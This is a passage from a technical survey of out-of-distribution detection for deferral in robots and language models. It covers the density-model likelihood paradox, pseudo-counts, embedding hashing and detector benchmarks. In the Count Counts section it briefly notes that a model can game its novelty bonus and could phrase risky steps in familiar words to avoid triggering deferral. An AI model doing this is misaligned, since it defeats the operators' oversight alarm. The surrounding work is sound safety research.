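Neither argument explains why simple images in particular get high densities. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) proposed an answer based on local intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which an image can vary while remaining the kind of image the model has learned. A flat grey picture can vary in far fewer ways than a photograph of a crowded shelf.

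Suppose a model in three dimensions spreads nearly all its probability over a square sheet, 1 unit on each side and a billionth of a unit thick. It puts the remaining millionth on a thread 1 unit long and a billionth of a unit wide and thick. The thread has a billionth of the sheet's volume, so its density is about 1,000 times higher. The model would generate a point on the thread only about once in a million samples, but an alarm based on density would score the thread as more familiar than the sheet.

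In images, the difference in volume can be far larger. Dauncey and colleagues calculated that all the handwritten digits in MNIST fit into a set of simple images that takes up only 10⁻¹¹⁶ of the space of possible images. If a model assigned this set a total probability of one in a million, the average density inside it would still be 10¹¹⁰ times that of a uniform distribution.

This account also explains why the reversal goes in one direction. Images more complex than the training data fill so much volume that a model giving them high density would often generate them, which does not happen. But the account does not explain why a network puts a spike of density on house numbers. Kamkari and colleagues point to earlier findings that flows concentrate on local patterns and on correlations between neighbouring pixels, which many kinds of image share.

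They also dispute that coordinates cause the failures seen in practice, because they think it very likely that no image belongs to both CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Le Lan and Dinh had argued that even slight random noise in the pixels gives every image some probability under both. In *Resultant*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) consider the ultimate cause unresolved.

### Repairs and the information they need

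Kamkari and colleagues use two thresholds to flag an input if its density is low, or if its density is high but its local intrinsic dimension is small. Both numbers come from the trained model, and the method needs no other data except training images to calibrate the dimension estimate. With a flow trained on CIFAR-10, this raised the AUROC for images of house numbers from 0.063 to 0.936, and a diffusion model improved by a similar amount. For images of faces, the flow reached only 0.655. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they assume the best pair of thresholds for each false alarm rate, and the model's owner can't know which pair is best without examples of unfamiliar images.

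Other repairs use outside information. A complexity correction lowers an image's density score if a standard compressor, such as the one in the PNG format, can shrink the image to a small file. A likelihood ratio divides the density by the density under a second, "background" model. This cancels the coordinate factor and, if both models favour simple images, much of the advantage those images have. But the background model has to represent unfamiliar inputs, and the owner must guess what those look like. Using density alone amounts to guessing that unfamiliar inputs are spread evenly over all possible images.

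Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, started from an identity for the average log density. Let P be the training distribution and Q another distribution. For a model that fits P perfectly, the average under P minus the average under Q is

D(Q‖P) + H(Q) − H(P)

H is entropy, which measures how varied the data are. D(Q‖P) measures how far Q differs from P and is never negative. When the training data's entropy exceeds the other data's by more than D(Q‖P), the difference is negative and the ranking is wrong. Adding random noise to the unfamiliar images raises their entropy. When Kim and Yoon added noise only to the house-number images, a standard deviation of about 0.01 was enough to bring the AUROC close to 1.

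A real detector doesn't know which images are unfamiliar, so their method, SPEM, adds more noise to images that look less like the training set. It measures likeness with a separate network that has already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and compares each new image with stored training images. The table gives some of their AUROC results for the same type of flow:

| Score | Extra information | Trained on CIFAR-10, tested on house numbers | Trained on CIFAR-10, tested on faces | Trained on digits, tested on clothing |
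|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density alone | None | 0.026 | 0.635 | 0.979 |
| Typicality test | Average log density of training data | 0.887 | 0.363 | 0.969 |
| Complexity correction | A compressor | 0.794 | 0.625 | 0.341 |
| Likelihood ratio | A background model | 0.851 | 0.702 | 0.087 |
| SPEM | Stored training images and a pretrained network | 0.992 | 0.983 | 1.000 |
| Likeness alone | Same as SPEM | 0.995 | 0.989 | 1.000 |

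The complexity correction and the likelihood ratio improve results on house numbers but greatly worsen them on the last test, which density alone almost solves. Li and colleagues found the same weakness in many proposed fixes and argue that a new score should at least match density in every case. Results also depend heavily on the setup. For CIFAR-10 and house numbers, the likelihood ratio scored 0.851 in this comparison but 0.299 in Kamkari and colleagues' comparison.

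The density model contributes almost nothing to SPEM's excellent results. Likeness alone scored at least as high as SPEM on nine of the ten dataset pairs that Kim and Yoon tested. When they discarded the image and gave the flow only the noise, the AUROC for house numbers was 0.994. To show that density can add something, they replaced the likeness measure with an artificial one that scored only 0.76. SPEM raised this to 0.82 for a flow trained on house numbers and tested on CIFAR-10, but density alone had already scored 0.997 on that pair.

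Likelihood ratios have worked better with language models, where a good background model is often available. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) uses a general model and a copy trained further on a particular kind of text. It divides a text's probability under the general model by its probability under the specialised copy, so a high ratio marks the text as unfamiliar. With internet newsgroup posts as the familiar text and sentences from film reviews as the unfamiliar text, probability alone had an AUROC of 0.008 and the ratio had an AUROC of 1.000.

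Length explains most of the first figure. A language model multiplies the probabilities of successive words to get the probability of a text. Ten words with a probability of 1 in 20 each give about 10⁻¹³, while 300 words with a probability of 1 in 10 each give 10⁻³⁰⁰. The short review looks far more familiar even though the model predicts each of its words less well. The ratio largely removes this effect because both models score the same text.

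The ratio can fail when the general model is a poor guide to what is unfamiliar. On spam text messages, which often contain deliberate misspellings, it scored 0.866, while probability alone scored 0.960. The ratio also did poorly on short questions. With a model specialised in mathematics, the ratio for the question scored only 0.13 at separating mathematical questions from general yes-or-no ones. When Zhang and colleagues had the specialised model answer each question and computed the ratio for the answer given the question, the score rose to 0.75. With a model specialised in law, the same method scored 0.13, while the ratio for the answer alone scored 0.89.

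### Whether pseudo-counts inherit the problem

A pseudo-count depends on the ratio of the density after the extra training, ρ′, to the density before, ρ. The argument that this protects it from the coordinate problem is a derivation, not an experimental result. A change of coordinates divides both densities by the same factor, |f′(x)|, because the factor depends on the input and not on the model's parameters, so the ratio stays the same. For example, if training raises the density at the sensor reading 0.5 from 1 to 1.1, it raises the density at the stored value x⁴ from 2 to 2.2, and the pseudo-count is 10 in both cases.

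Published results support both parts of this argument. Le Lan and Dinh cite Bellemare and colleagues' exploration measure as independent of the representation. Dauncey and colleagues proved that changing coordinates does not change the gradient of the log density with respect to the model's parameters, so the training step does not change either.

The protection applies only to the short formula based on prediction gain. The full formula contains the term 1 − ρ′, which makes sense for probabilities but not for densities, and in the sensor example it would give counts of −1 and −12. The derivation also covers only one model written in two coordinate systems. A new network trained on hue and saturation instead of red, green and blue might generalise differently, so its counts could differ.

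Errors of generalisation remain even when the coordinates cancel. Suppose the density model is the Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions with a fixed spread, and it learns only its centre, which it estimates as the average of n past inputs. Training on one more input at a distance r moves the centre towards that input and raises the input's log density by about r²/n, so its pseudo-count is about n/r². After a million inputs, a typical sample has a pseudo-count of about 1,000, while data with half the spread has about 4,000. The exact centre, which no sample comes near, has an infinite count because training on it leaves its density unchanged. If the model also learns its overall spread, the centre's count falls to about 2,000, which is still twice that of a typical sample.

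A direct test would train a density model on CIFAR-10 and check whether images of house numbers get lower pseudo-counts than new CIFAR-10 images. In *Likelihood Regret*, Xiao, Yan and Amit (2020) ran a similar test with a variational autoencoder, which has an encoder that compresses an image into a short code and a decoder that rebuilds the image from it. They scored each image by how much its log density rose after many steps of further training on that image alone, whereas a pseudo-count uses a single step.

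When they retrained only the encoder, the AUROC for house numbers was 0.876, compared with 0.161 for density alone. When they retrained the decoder as well, the AUROC fell to 0.195 for house numbers and was 0.002 for random noise images. They explain that a model that can change all its parameters can fit any single image, familiar or not. A pseudo-count normally comes from updating the whole model, as in the version that failed, but it uses only one step, which leaves much less room for overfitting.

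The gradient method of Dauncey and colleagues is closer to measuring the effect of a single training step. For a small step of ordinary gradient descent, the prediction gain is about the learning rate times the squared length of the gradient. Dauncey and colleagues found that a few layers of the network account for most of this length and can hide useful information in the others, so they measured each layer separately. They flagged both unusually small and unusually large gradients, while a pseudo-count treats every small gain as a sign of familiarity.

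Even with these improvements, a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 had an AUROC of 0.87 for house numbers but 0.52 for faces. When the model was trained on ImageNet photographs instead, its AUROC for faces was 0.30. Scoring five images together raised the two results for faces to 0.95 and 0.85. A robot could also pool five frames, but it would probably gain less because successive frames show almost the same view.

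## How embeddings make new situations look familiar or familiar ones look new

In Kim and Yoon's tests, almost all of the ability to separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones came from a pretrained network that measured similarity. Such a network turns each input into a vector called an embedding. A count built on embeddings can use only the information the network keeps. If two situations have the same embedding, a hash table, a density model and a coin-flip network will each give them the same count, even if the robot has met one 5,000 times and never met the other. If one situation produces thousands of slightly different embeddings, its visits may be spread over thousands of counters, so that each visit looks like the first.

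### Choosing what the hash receives

Tang and colleagues measured how the length of a SimHash code affects an exploring agent. They hashed the pixels of two Atari games and weakened the bonus for longer codes, to keep its average size about the same. These are the average scores after 50 million steps:

| Bits in the code | 16 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frostbite | 3,326 | 4,029 | 3,932 | 4,683 | 1,117 |
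| Venture | 0 | 218 | 142 | 263 | 306 |

These scores reflect Tang and colleagues' findings that 16-bit codes merged states that differ in meaning and that 512-bit codes made trivial details in Frostbite look new. The same agent without any bonus scored 2,869 in Frostbite and 121 in Venture, so 512-bit codes were much worse than no counts in Frostbite but the best choice in Venture. These game scores are only indirect evidence, but they give a designer no reason to expect one code length to suit every environment.

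Changing the input to the hash mattered as much as changing its length. Tang and colleagues compared raw pixels with a coarse grid of average colours, which records where large objects are and ignores small movements, and with codes from an autoencoder:

| Input to the hash | Frostbite | Montezuma's Revenge | Solaris | Venture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 2,869 | 0 | 2,758 | 121 |
| Pixels | 4,683 | 0 | 2,897 | 263 |
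| Colour grid | 3,150 | 238 | 1,201 | 616 |
| Autoencoder | 5,214 | 75 | 4,467 | 445 |

Each score is an average of only three to five runs, so small differences mean little. The colour grid did best in Montezuma's Revenge and Venture, but in Solaris it scored far below the agent without a bonus.

In a more controlled test on Montezuma's Revenge, Tang and colleagues built a code by hand from the game's memory, using the room number, the player's position on a coarse grid and the state of a few objects. After 1,000 rounds of training, this agent scored 5,661. When they changed the code only by adding the positions of the enemies in the first two rooms, the score fell to 1,672. The enemies' movement kept producing new codes, so the agent could collect bonuses by watching them from a distance instead of entering other rooms.

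Replacing the enemy positions with random numbers gave a score of 3,112, better than the real positions gave, which surprised Tang and colleagues. This is probably because random values split every place's visits in the same proportion. With 50 possible values, a place with 1,000 visits has a count of about 20 per code and a place with 100 visits has about 2, so the more visited place still has the higher count. Real enemy positions, by contrast, make only the places with a view of enemies look new. Random values would also cause problems for an alarm with a fixed threshold, because they would reduce a count of 1,000 to about 20.

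An exploring agent did best when its counter left out the enemies, although the player has to dodge them to survive. If a warehouse robot's counter left out people, an aisle with someone lying in it would get the same count as the empty aisle, perhaps 5,000. If the counter included people, its counts would build up slowly. With 100 squares for the robot and 100 for one person, there are 10,000 combinations, so 5,000 trips of one frame each would leave at least half of them at zero. The robot would call the operator constantly during its first months. Separate counters for the robot's position and its distance from the nearest person would fill up faster, but they would miss new combinations of familiar positions and distances.

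### Language-model responses in the same few buckets

Learned embeddings might spare the designer from choosing these details by hand. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) tried this in *CDE* with a language model learning to solve mathematics problems. To reward unusual lines of reasoning, they needed to count how often the model had already produced a similar response.

The model's last layer produces one vector for each token (a word or part of a word) in the problem and the response. Dai and colleagues condensed these into a single vector by taking the last, the second-to-last or the average. They then counted the responses with SimHash, as Tang and colleagues had counted frames. Most responses fell into the same bucket or neighbouring ones. Dai and colleagues concluded that a single vector of fixed length cannot describe a long chain of reasoning well enough, and turned to other measures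 of novelty.

Dai and colleagues' evidence is a histogram of visits per bucket, but they do not state the code length or which of the three ways of condensing the vectors they used. They also had no set of responses labelled as new or familiar in their reasoning, so nobody can tell how often a new idea received a high count. Some of the crowding may have been correct, because responses that really are alike belong in one bucket, and the project began from the observation that this kind of training makes models settle early on a few patterns.

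One possible mechanism, which Dai and colleagues did not test, is that all the embeddings share a large common part. Suppose that each embedding has length 1 and is the sum of a shared mean vector and a deviation specific to the response. If the mean accounts for 95% of the squared length and the deviations of two unrelated responses are at right angles, the two embeddings have a cosine similarity of 0.95, an angle of about 18 degrees, and share a 16-bit code with probability 0.18. Subtracting the mean leaves only the deviations, which share a code with probability 0.000015. For a response unrelated to any of a million logged ones, this lowers the expected count from about 182,000 to about 15.

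Averaging over tokens can create such a common part. Suppose each token's vector is a shared mean of length 1 plus an independent deviation of length 3. Two token vectors then have a cosine similarity of 0.1. In an average over 1,000 tokens, the mean keeps its length while the deviations largely cancel, so two such averages have a similarity of 0.99. Two unrelated responses would then share a 16-bit code about half the time. Using the last token avoids the averaging, but the prompt included an instruction to end every response with a line of the same form, which could make the last-token vectors similar too.

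### Centring, whitening and counting by direction

Centring (subtracting the mean) works better than lengthening the codes in this example, where two related responses have a cosine similarity of 0.99 and two unrelated ones have 0.95. With 16 bits, the related pair is only 2.6 times as likely to share a code as the unrelated pair. Centring lowers the similarities to 0.8 and 0, which raises the ratio to about 1,700. Reaching the same ratio without centring would require 123 bits, and the related pair would then share a code only 0.3% of the time, compared with 2.6% for centred embeddings with 16 bits.

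Herman (2026), in *Closed Forms and Synthetic Twins*, found a large effect of this kind in document search. An index that sorts embeddings with SimHash recovered only 13.6% of the results that an exact search with the same embeddings would return. Centring the embeddings more than tripled this share. Herman also proved that the published guarantee for such an index contains a hidden factor of 1/(1 − c), where c is the embeddings' average cosine similarity. When c is 0.95, the factor is 20.

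Whitening goes further than centring by rescaling the embeddings so that they vary equally in every direction. This should help because language-model embeddings are very uneven. According to *ACE* (2026), a paper on recommendation systems, most of them lie in a narrow region and line up along a few dominant directions. But if a direction has a standard deviation of 0.01, whitening stretches it a hundredfold, whether it carries meaning or noise. *ACE* argues that whitening removes the differences in variance that gave the embeddings their structure.

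In Herman's measurements, whitening improved the efficiency of the SimHash index no more than centring did, and it displaced about 15% of the original nearest results, compared with about 8% for centring. With another network's embeddings, whitening replaced 62% of each query's ten nearest neighbours on average. These results are about finding the closest documents. They make centring a sensible first thing to try on a novelty count, but nobody has shown that it would have fixed the counts of Dai and colleagues.

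SimHash also misses one kind of novelty after centring, because it ignores an input's distance from the mean. An input in a familiar direction gets the same code as the familiar inputs, even if it is ten times as far from the mean as any logged one.

A count can instead correct for the uneven spread itself. For an embedding φ, one established exploration bonus is

√(φᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ), where Λ = λI + Σᵢ φᵢφᵢᵀ

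The sum runs over all past embeddings, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small constant. The matrix Λ measures how much past data lies along each direction. If each state has its own direction, the bonus is 1/√(n + λ), which is almost the ordinary count bonus.

In the example with the large common mean, if λ is 1 and there are a million logged responses, a new response whose deviation points in an unseen direction gets a bonus of about 0.22, which corresponds to a count of 20. If 1,000 of the logged responses had the same deviation, the count would be about 1,000. SimHash without centring would give the response with the unseen deviation a count of about 182,000.

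Dai and colleagues judged that inverting the matrix would take too much computation for embeddings of this size. They trained several value estimators on different samples of the data and used their disagreement instead. They proved that in a simplified linear setting, this disagreement converges to this bonus, up to a constant factor. The disagreement fell during training and, as expected of a novelty signal, was lower on the training problems than on new mathematics problems or science questions from another benchmark. They did not report how well it distinguishes individual familiar cases from new ones. All the estimators also use the same network's features, so they cannot detect anything those features leave out.

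### When all distances are nearly equal

Uneven directions make unrelated inputs look alike, but having too many directions can cause the opposite error and make related inputs look unrelated. Suppose each frame is a random point with D independent coordinates, each with a standard deviation of 1. The typical distance between two points is about √(2D), but the standard deviation of that distance stays close to 1 however large D is. With 10 coordinates, distances are about 4.4, give or take 1. With 1,000 coordinates, they are about 44.7, give or take 1, so the nearest point is almost as far away as the farthest, an effect called distance concentration.

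Distances between real camera frames are more useful than the 307,200 pixels in each frame suggest. If a frame depended only on the robot's position and heading, three numbers would determine it, and the frames would lie on a curved three-dimensional surface inside the pixel space. How strongly distances concentrate depends much more on this intrinsic dimension than on the number of pixels. But anything else that varies independently, such as sensor noise, reflections and the pattern of boxes on the shelves, raises the intrinsic dimension.

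For example, suppose that ten coordinates with a standard deviation of 1 describe the robot's situation and another 10,000 with a standard deviation of 0.1 contain only noise. Together, the noise coordinates contribute ten times as much squared length as the situation coordinates. Two frames of the same situation are then about 85 degrees apart, while two frames of unrelated situations are 90 degrees apart. The probability of sharing a 16-bit code is about 0.00004 for the first pair and 0.000015 for the second, so the robot's usual aisle would look almost as new as the car park.

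Counting neighbours within a fixed radius, as *SUN* does to pick exploration goals, avoids the random boundaries of a hash, but the counts can still be very sensitive to the choice of radius. In evenly spread data of intrinsic dimension d, the number of neighbours within a radius r grows in proportion to rᵈ. If a familiar frame has 1,000 neighbours within some radius, reducing that radius by 10% leaves 810 of them when d is 2, but only 0.03 on average when d is 100. In the second case, a robot with the smaller radius would usually count zero neighbours and treat the familiar frame as new.

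*SUN* first puts all features on a common scale so that one radius works for both metres and degrees. This corrects part of the uneven spread, though a quantity that appears in five correlated features still counts five times. *SUN* can look up the counts it stored with past samples, but a robot that defers must compute the count for its current frame. With a million stored embeddings of 768 numbers each, this takes about 768 million multiplications per frame unless the robot uses an approximate search.

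### Features that leave out the novelty

An embedding can fix the problem of noisy dimensions by discarding them, but a network can discard too much. Suppose a network learns to tell aisles from loading docks, and shelf height is enough to do so. Its embedding may then leave out the floor. If it does, an aisle with an oil spill would get the same embedding as a clean aisle, and therefore the same count of 5,000. This mapping of unfamiliar inputs onto familiar features is called feature collapse. Longer codes, centring and more data about clean floors cannot help, because the embedding removes the difference before counting begins.

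Tang and colleagues had a related problem with their autoencoder, which produced numbers between 0 and 1 and rounded them to get a binary code. Two different frames could produce 0.6 and 0.7, which both round to 1, so the frames could get the same code even though the decoder could still use the difference to reconstruct each one perfectly.

They solved this by adding random noise of up to 0.3 in either direction to each number during training. The decoder can then distinguish two frames with certainty only if at least one number differs between them by more than 0.6. Two numbers between 0 and 1 that far apart must lie on opposite sides of 0.5, so they round to different bits. But this encourages different codes only for frames in the training data. If no training frame contained an oil spill, training does nothing to give a spill a different code from a clean floor.

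Distance-preserving networks aim to cover unseen inputs too. Their designers constrain the network so that, for any two inputs x and y and their embeddings h(x) and h(y),

a × |x − y| ≤ |h(x) − h(y)| ≤ b × |x − y|

If a is above zero, two different inputs can never have the same embedding. One way to achieve this is to have each layer add a correction to its input and to limit how fast that correction can change. If the correction changes at most half as fast as the input, each layer multiplies distances by between 0.5 and 1.5. After ten such layers, the bounds are about 0.001 and 58 times the original distance. Limiting the correction to a tenth of the input's rate of change tightens these bounds to 0.35 and 2.6, but leaves the network little freedom to reshape its inputs.

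The constraint also preserves pixel distances, including those caused by shadows and sensor noise, which the embedding was supposed to remove. The counting studies in this section did not test networks with this constraint, so their benefit for visit counts is inferred only from the formula.

Another approach is to use an encoder that has learned from much broader data than the agent's own, and so has had reason to represent more kinds of difference. Kazanskii and Kasianov (2025), in *Prior Distribution and Model Confidence*, compared encoders in this role. They stored embeddings of the ImageNet training photographs and accepted a classifier's answer about a new photograph only if enough stored ones lay within a set distance. They then measured how much of the largest possible gain in accuracy this filter achieved. These are the results for one classifier on a fresh set of photographs that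 resembles ImageNet:

| Encoder | Training data | Numbers per embedding | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V2 | ImageNet with labels | 1,000 | 0.17 |
| DINO-V1 (ViT-B/16) | ImageNet without labels | 768 | 0.35 |
| DINO-V2 (ViT-B/14) | 142 million photographs without labels | 768 | 0.41 |

Kazanskii and Kasianov attribute most of DINO-V2's advantage to its broader training data. Training data cannot explain the gap between the first two encoders, which were trained on the same photographs. Feature collapse might explain it, because a network trained on labels can ignore features that don't help it name the object. But the two networks also have very different designs, so the comparison doesn't establish the cause.

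With every encoder except the two versions of DINO-V2, the filter worked best when it required just one stored photograph nearby, so counting more neighbours added nothing useful. This is discouraging for visit counts, which rest on the assumption that 50 neighbours are better evidence than one.

Kazanskii and Kasianov tried to detect unfamiliar images by their closeness to the nearest stored photograph. The AUROC was 0.59 for the set that resembles ImageNet and 0.85 for ObjectNet, which differs from ImageNet more. The 0.59 may be reasonable, because the first set contains little that is new. But a system that used this score to decide when to defer could still miss many errors, because the classifier in the table answered 31% of that set incorrectly.

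### Codes that change during training

The autoencoder of Tang and colleagues kept learning while the agent played, so a place's code could change, leaving its earlier visits counted under the old code. Longer codes lose their history faster. Suppose each bit has a 1% chance of flipping at each encoder update. A 64-bit code then has a 53% chance of surviving one update unchanged and about a 0.2% chance of surviving ten, while a 16-bit code has a 20% chance of surviving ten. Tang and colleagues updated their autoencoder every three rounds over 500 rounds, or about 167 times, so even a small flipping rate would have erased most of the history.

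The autoencoder's design slowed this drift. For frames that it already reconstructed well, its outputs tended to be very close to 0 or 1, where further training hardly moves them. An extra term in the training objective also pushed intermediate outputs towards 0 or 1. The agent with autoencoder codes had the best scores of the three versions in Frostbite, Freeway and Solaris, so any remaining drift did not ruin exploration. But the design protects rare frames less than familiar ones. Their codes are the most likely to move, and a deferring agent depends most on the counts for these rare frames.

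Freezing the encoder stops the drift but makes any feature collapse permanent. A compromise is to keep the raw frames, update the encoder occasionally and recompute every code after each update. At 100 frames a second, recomputing the codes for a million frames would take a little under three hours. Recalculating the mean used for centring from new data also changes the codes, so they would need to be recomputed then too. Herman lists the need to refit such corrections as a collection changes as one of their main practical drawbacks.

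### Coin-flip counts over language-model states

Several recent methods count language-model states with the Coin Flip Network, and they differ in how they handle drift. *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* uses a fixed language model to encode each prompt and response together as the model's last hidden state, and trains only a small network on top to predict the coin flips. The codes therefore cannot drift, but each response is a single vector, as in the hashing experiment of Dai and colleagues.

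*Count Counts* keeps a separate copy of the language model for counting and gives every token its own estimate, so a new step in the middle of a long response isn't averaged out. After preliminary training, the highest novelty scores went mostly to new reasoning paths, Python code and its output, and specialised mathematical terms. Of these, only the new reasoning paths are clearly what the method was meant to detect. Code can be a routine way to write a familiar calculation, so an alarm based on these scores might go off because of the format.

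The method therefore keeps only the highest-scoring tokens in each response and drops isolated ones. A model in training can learn to raise its own novelty score, so the method also removes the bonus from repetition, needless code and rare characters that the model produces only to collect it. A model with a reason to avoid deferral could instead learn to lower its score by phrasing a new and risky step in familiar words. None of these studies tested that case.

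Zhang and colleagues developed a tree search that shares counts between different wordings of the same idea. They proved that, in an idealised search where every inferior idea has m equivalent wordings, keeping separate counts eventually wastes m times as much exploration as sharing them. Their method uses the hidden states of the model doing the reasoning. For each step, it averages the novelty scores of the most novel 30% of tokens, after dropping short runs, and converts the average into a count.

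In one geometry problem, two branches that continued the same algebra had counts of 11.8 and 12.5, while a branch that used a different theorem had 8.5. Counts matched meaning much less closely across a larger sample. Zhang and colleagues took eight steps from the same problem's search tree and checked whether the step closest to a given step in count was also the closest in meaning. It was in 24% to 29% of cases, compared with 14% for random guessing. This is partly because a count is a single number, so two unrelated ideas that the model has explored ten times each should have the same count. Closeness in count is therefore an imperfect test of whether the counting works.

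Zhang and colleagues freeze the counting network once training ends, so a model can't make a strange idea look familiar by repeating it. Their formula has another weakness when used for deferral, though they did not test it. The counting network is a single linear map, and training changes it mainly along the directions in which the training data lie. If a hidden state points in a new direction, its count depends largely on the map's random initial weights.

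## How counts compare with other out-of-distribution detectors

A visit count measures how much past experience is close to the present situation. Other detectors measure different things, such as whether the agent's predictions still come true, and some catch changes that state counts cannot detect. The main tests of detectors on agents leave out hashed counts, so much of the comparison relies on the methods most similar to them.

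### What each detector measures

Nearest-neighbour detectors measure the distance from a new input to the closest past inputs. They must store past inputs and search them for every new one. Pasarkar and Dieng (2026), in *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, object that this search takes a lot of time while the system is running.

Mahalanobis distance needs only the mean of the past data and their covariance, which describes how the data spread and which quantities rise and fall together. The score for an input x is

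(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

where μ is the mean and Σ the covariance matrix. Suppose that a warehouse robot's speed and motor current have a correlation of 0.9. If both are two standard deviations above average, the score is about 4. If the speed is two above and the current two below, the score is 80, although each reading is equally unusual on its own. The method works best when the data form a single oval cloud. A robot that works in two aisles 10 metres apart has a mean position halfway between them, inside the shelving. Mahalanobis distance treats that spot as the most familiar of all, while a visit count there would be zero.

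Detectors based on a classifier's confidence need no past data once the classifier is trained. The simplest flags an input if its most likely class has a low probability. Energy scores instead use the raw outputs from which the classifier computes these probabilities. The energy is minus the logarithm of the sum of the outputs' exponentials, and higher energy suggests an unfamiliar input. With two classes, raw outputs of 2 and 0 give the first class a probability of 0.88, and so do outputs of 12 and 10, but the energy is −2.1 for the first pair and −12.1 for the second. Pasarkar and Dieng warn that classifiers are often confidently wrong about unfamiliar inputs, and that these methods don't use the network's internal representations of the training data.

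Reconstruction detectors train an autoencoder on familiar inputs and flag inputs that the autoencoder rebuilds badly. A powerful autoencoder can also rebuild inputs unlike any it has trained on, so the detector misses them.

Ensemble disagreement compares the predictions of several models trained on different samples of the same data. These predictions tend to differ more where data are scarce. The score depends only on the predictions, so the detector misses mistakes that all the models share.

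### Random network distillation

Random network distillation (RND) began, like pseudo-counts, as a way to reward exploration. It uses two neural networks that each turn an input into a list of numbers. The target network, g, has random weights that never change. The predictor, f, trains on the agent's past inputs to produce the same numbers as the target. The novelty score is the distance between the two outputs:

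score(x) = |f(x) − g(x)|

After enough training, the predictor closely matches the target on familiar inputs. It has not been trained on unfamiliar ones, so the two networks' outputs there usually differ. The target's outputs have no meaning and depend only on the input. RND predicts these outputs rather than outcomes, so a familiar place where outcomes are partly random can still get a low score.

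In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) applied RND to the embeddings a robot's policy computes from its cameras and joints. They made the predictor slightly larger than the target so it could fit the familiar data well. They also reused the policy's own image encoder, which let them train the detector on as few as ten successful runs. RND can't detect any difference the encoder discards, and neither could a count of the same embeddings.

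RND stores no past inputs after training, but it doesn't count visits either. The size of its score depends on the networks and on how long the predictor trains, so the robot's owner has to set the threshold using familiar examples. The predictor can also generalise too well. Suppose both networks are linear and the inputs have two features, one for a forklift and one for a person. If the predictor has learned the target's output for each alone, it also gets the right output for both together. RND's score is then zero, so it raises no alarm even though the combination is missing from the log. An exact count would trigger the alarm because it would be zero for that combination. Real networks are not linear, so RND's score would rarely be exactly zero.

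### A familiar place that has changed

All these detectors can miss a change in what happens next. Waxing the floor, for example, leaves a count of 5,000 unchanged. Suppose that over 5,000 stops from 1 metre per second on the dry floor, the robot needed an average of 0.50 metres to stop, with a standard deviation of 0.05 metres. On the wax, it needs 0.90 metres.

At the moment of braking, the position, speed and command are all familiar, so counting state-action pairs works no better than counting states. The camera image may look the same too. An ensemble would also give no warning, because all its models were trained on the dry floor and predict 0.50 metres. Even after the slide, the robot may be at a point it crosses every day, which also has a high count.

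A transition model predicts the next state from the present state and action. If it predicts that the robot will stop after 0.50 metres, the observed error is 0.40 metres, or eight standard deviations. An error this large reveals the wax, but only after the robot has slid once. No detector that relies on outcomes can detect the wax sooner, so the robot still needs enough free space to slide once safely.

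A count can detect the same change if it includes the outcome. The robot could use a separate bucket for each combination of place, command and stopping distance, with the distance rounded to 10 centimetres. Nearly all 5,000 earlier stops would fall into the buckets for 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 metres, so a stop after 0.9 metres would have a count of zero. But with ten possible stopping distances, the robot would have ten times as many buckets to fill.

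Transition models have the opposite weakness. If the robot rolls onto smooth tarmac in the car park, its wheels may respond exactly as the model predicts. The prediction error then stays low even though the robot has never been there and a well-designed visit count is zero.

| Detector | What it needs | What it stores | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit count | A rule for dividing states into buckets | Counters | New outcomes in familiar states |
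| Nearest-neighbour distance | A useful measure of distance | Past inputs | New outcomes in familiar states |
| Mahalanobis distance | Data in a roughly oval cloud | A mean and a covariance matrix | Gaps inside the cloud |
| Confidence or energy | A trained classifier | Nothing extra | Unfamiliar inputs that resemble a known class |
| Reconstruction error | Training on familiar inputs | An autoencoder | Unfamiliar inputs that are easy to rebuild |
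| Ensemble disagreement | Several trained models | All the models | Mistakes that the models share |
| RND | Training on familiar inputs | Two networks | Unfamiliar inputs to which the predictor generalises |
| Transition error | Records of actions and their outcomes | A model of what happens next | New places that behave as predicted |

### Eight detectors on a lunar lander

Mittag and colleagues tried out OOD-RL-Bench in July 2026 on LunarLander, a simulation in which a trained policy fires engines to land a small craft. Each state has eight numbers giving the craft's position, velocity, tilt, rate of turn and leg contacts. They fitted eight detectors to 30 normal episodes of at most 500 steps. They then introduced each of nine anomalies a third of the way through 20 further episodes, leaving 334 steps to detect it.

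Five of the anomalies alter the recorded observations by adding noise, setting some readings to zero, shuffling readings in time, shifting all readings to a new range (a regime switch) or delaying them. The other four act on the craft while it flies. A stuck actuator repeats an old engine command, dynamics scaling enlarges every change in the state, gradual drift introduces this enlargement slowly, and action-conditioned dynamics applies it only when the main engine fires.

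A detector can seem to work in such a test just because its score changes as an episode goes on. If a warehouse robot starts every shift at the same charging point and then spreads out, its counts would fall even on a normal day. If a tester compared the end of a faulty shift with its beginning, the counts would appear to detect the fault. Mittag and colleagues therefore used a matched-time control, which compares scores at the same step, such as step 300, of a faulty episode and a normal episode with the same random seed. One detector, which measures how quickly similar trajectories diverge (Lyapunov divergence), had an AUROC of 0.901 without this control and 0.539 with it.

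These are the averages over the nine anomalies, with the control for AUROC and FPR at 95% TPR:

| Detector | AUROC | FPR at 95% TPR | Delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transition ensemble | 0.874 | 0.378 | 272 |
| Time-series features | 0.839 | 0.384 | 49 |
| Kernel density | 0.730 | 0.609 | 163 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.720 | 0.642 | 132 |
| Autoencoder | 0.705 | 0.668 | 130 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.649 | 0.743 | 109 |
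| Lyapunov divergence | 0.539 | 0.742 | 262 |
| Cumulative sum | 0.495 | 0.806 | 146 |

The transition ensemble draws several predictions of the next state from each of its models and uses the error of the closest one as its score. Time-series features summarise a short window of recent states, and the cumulative sum adds up small deviations over time.

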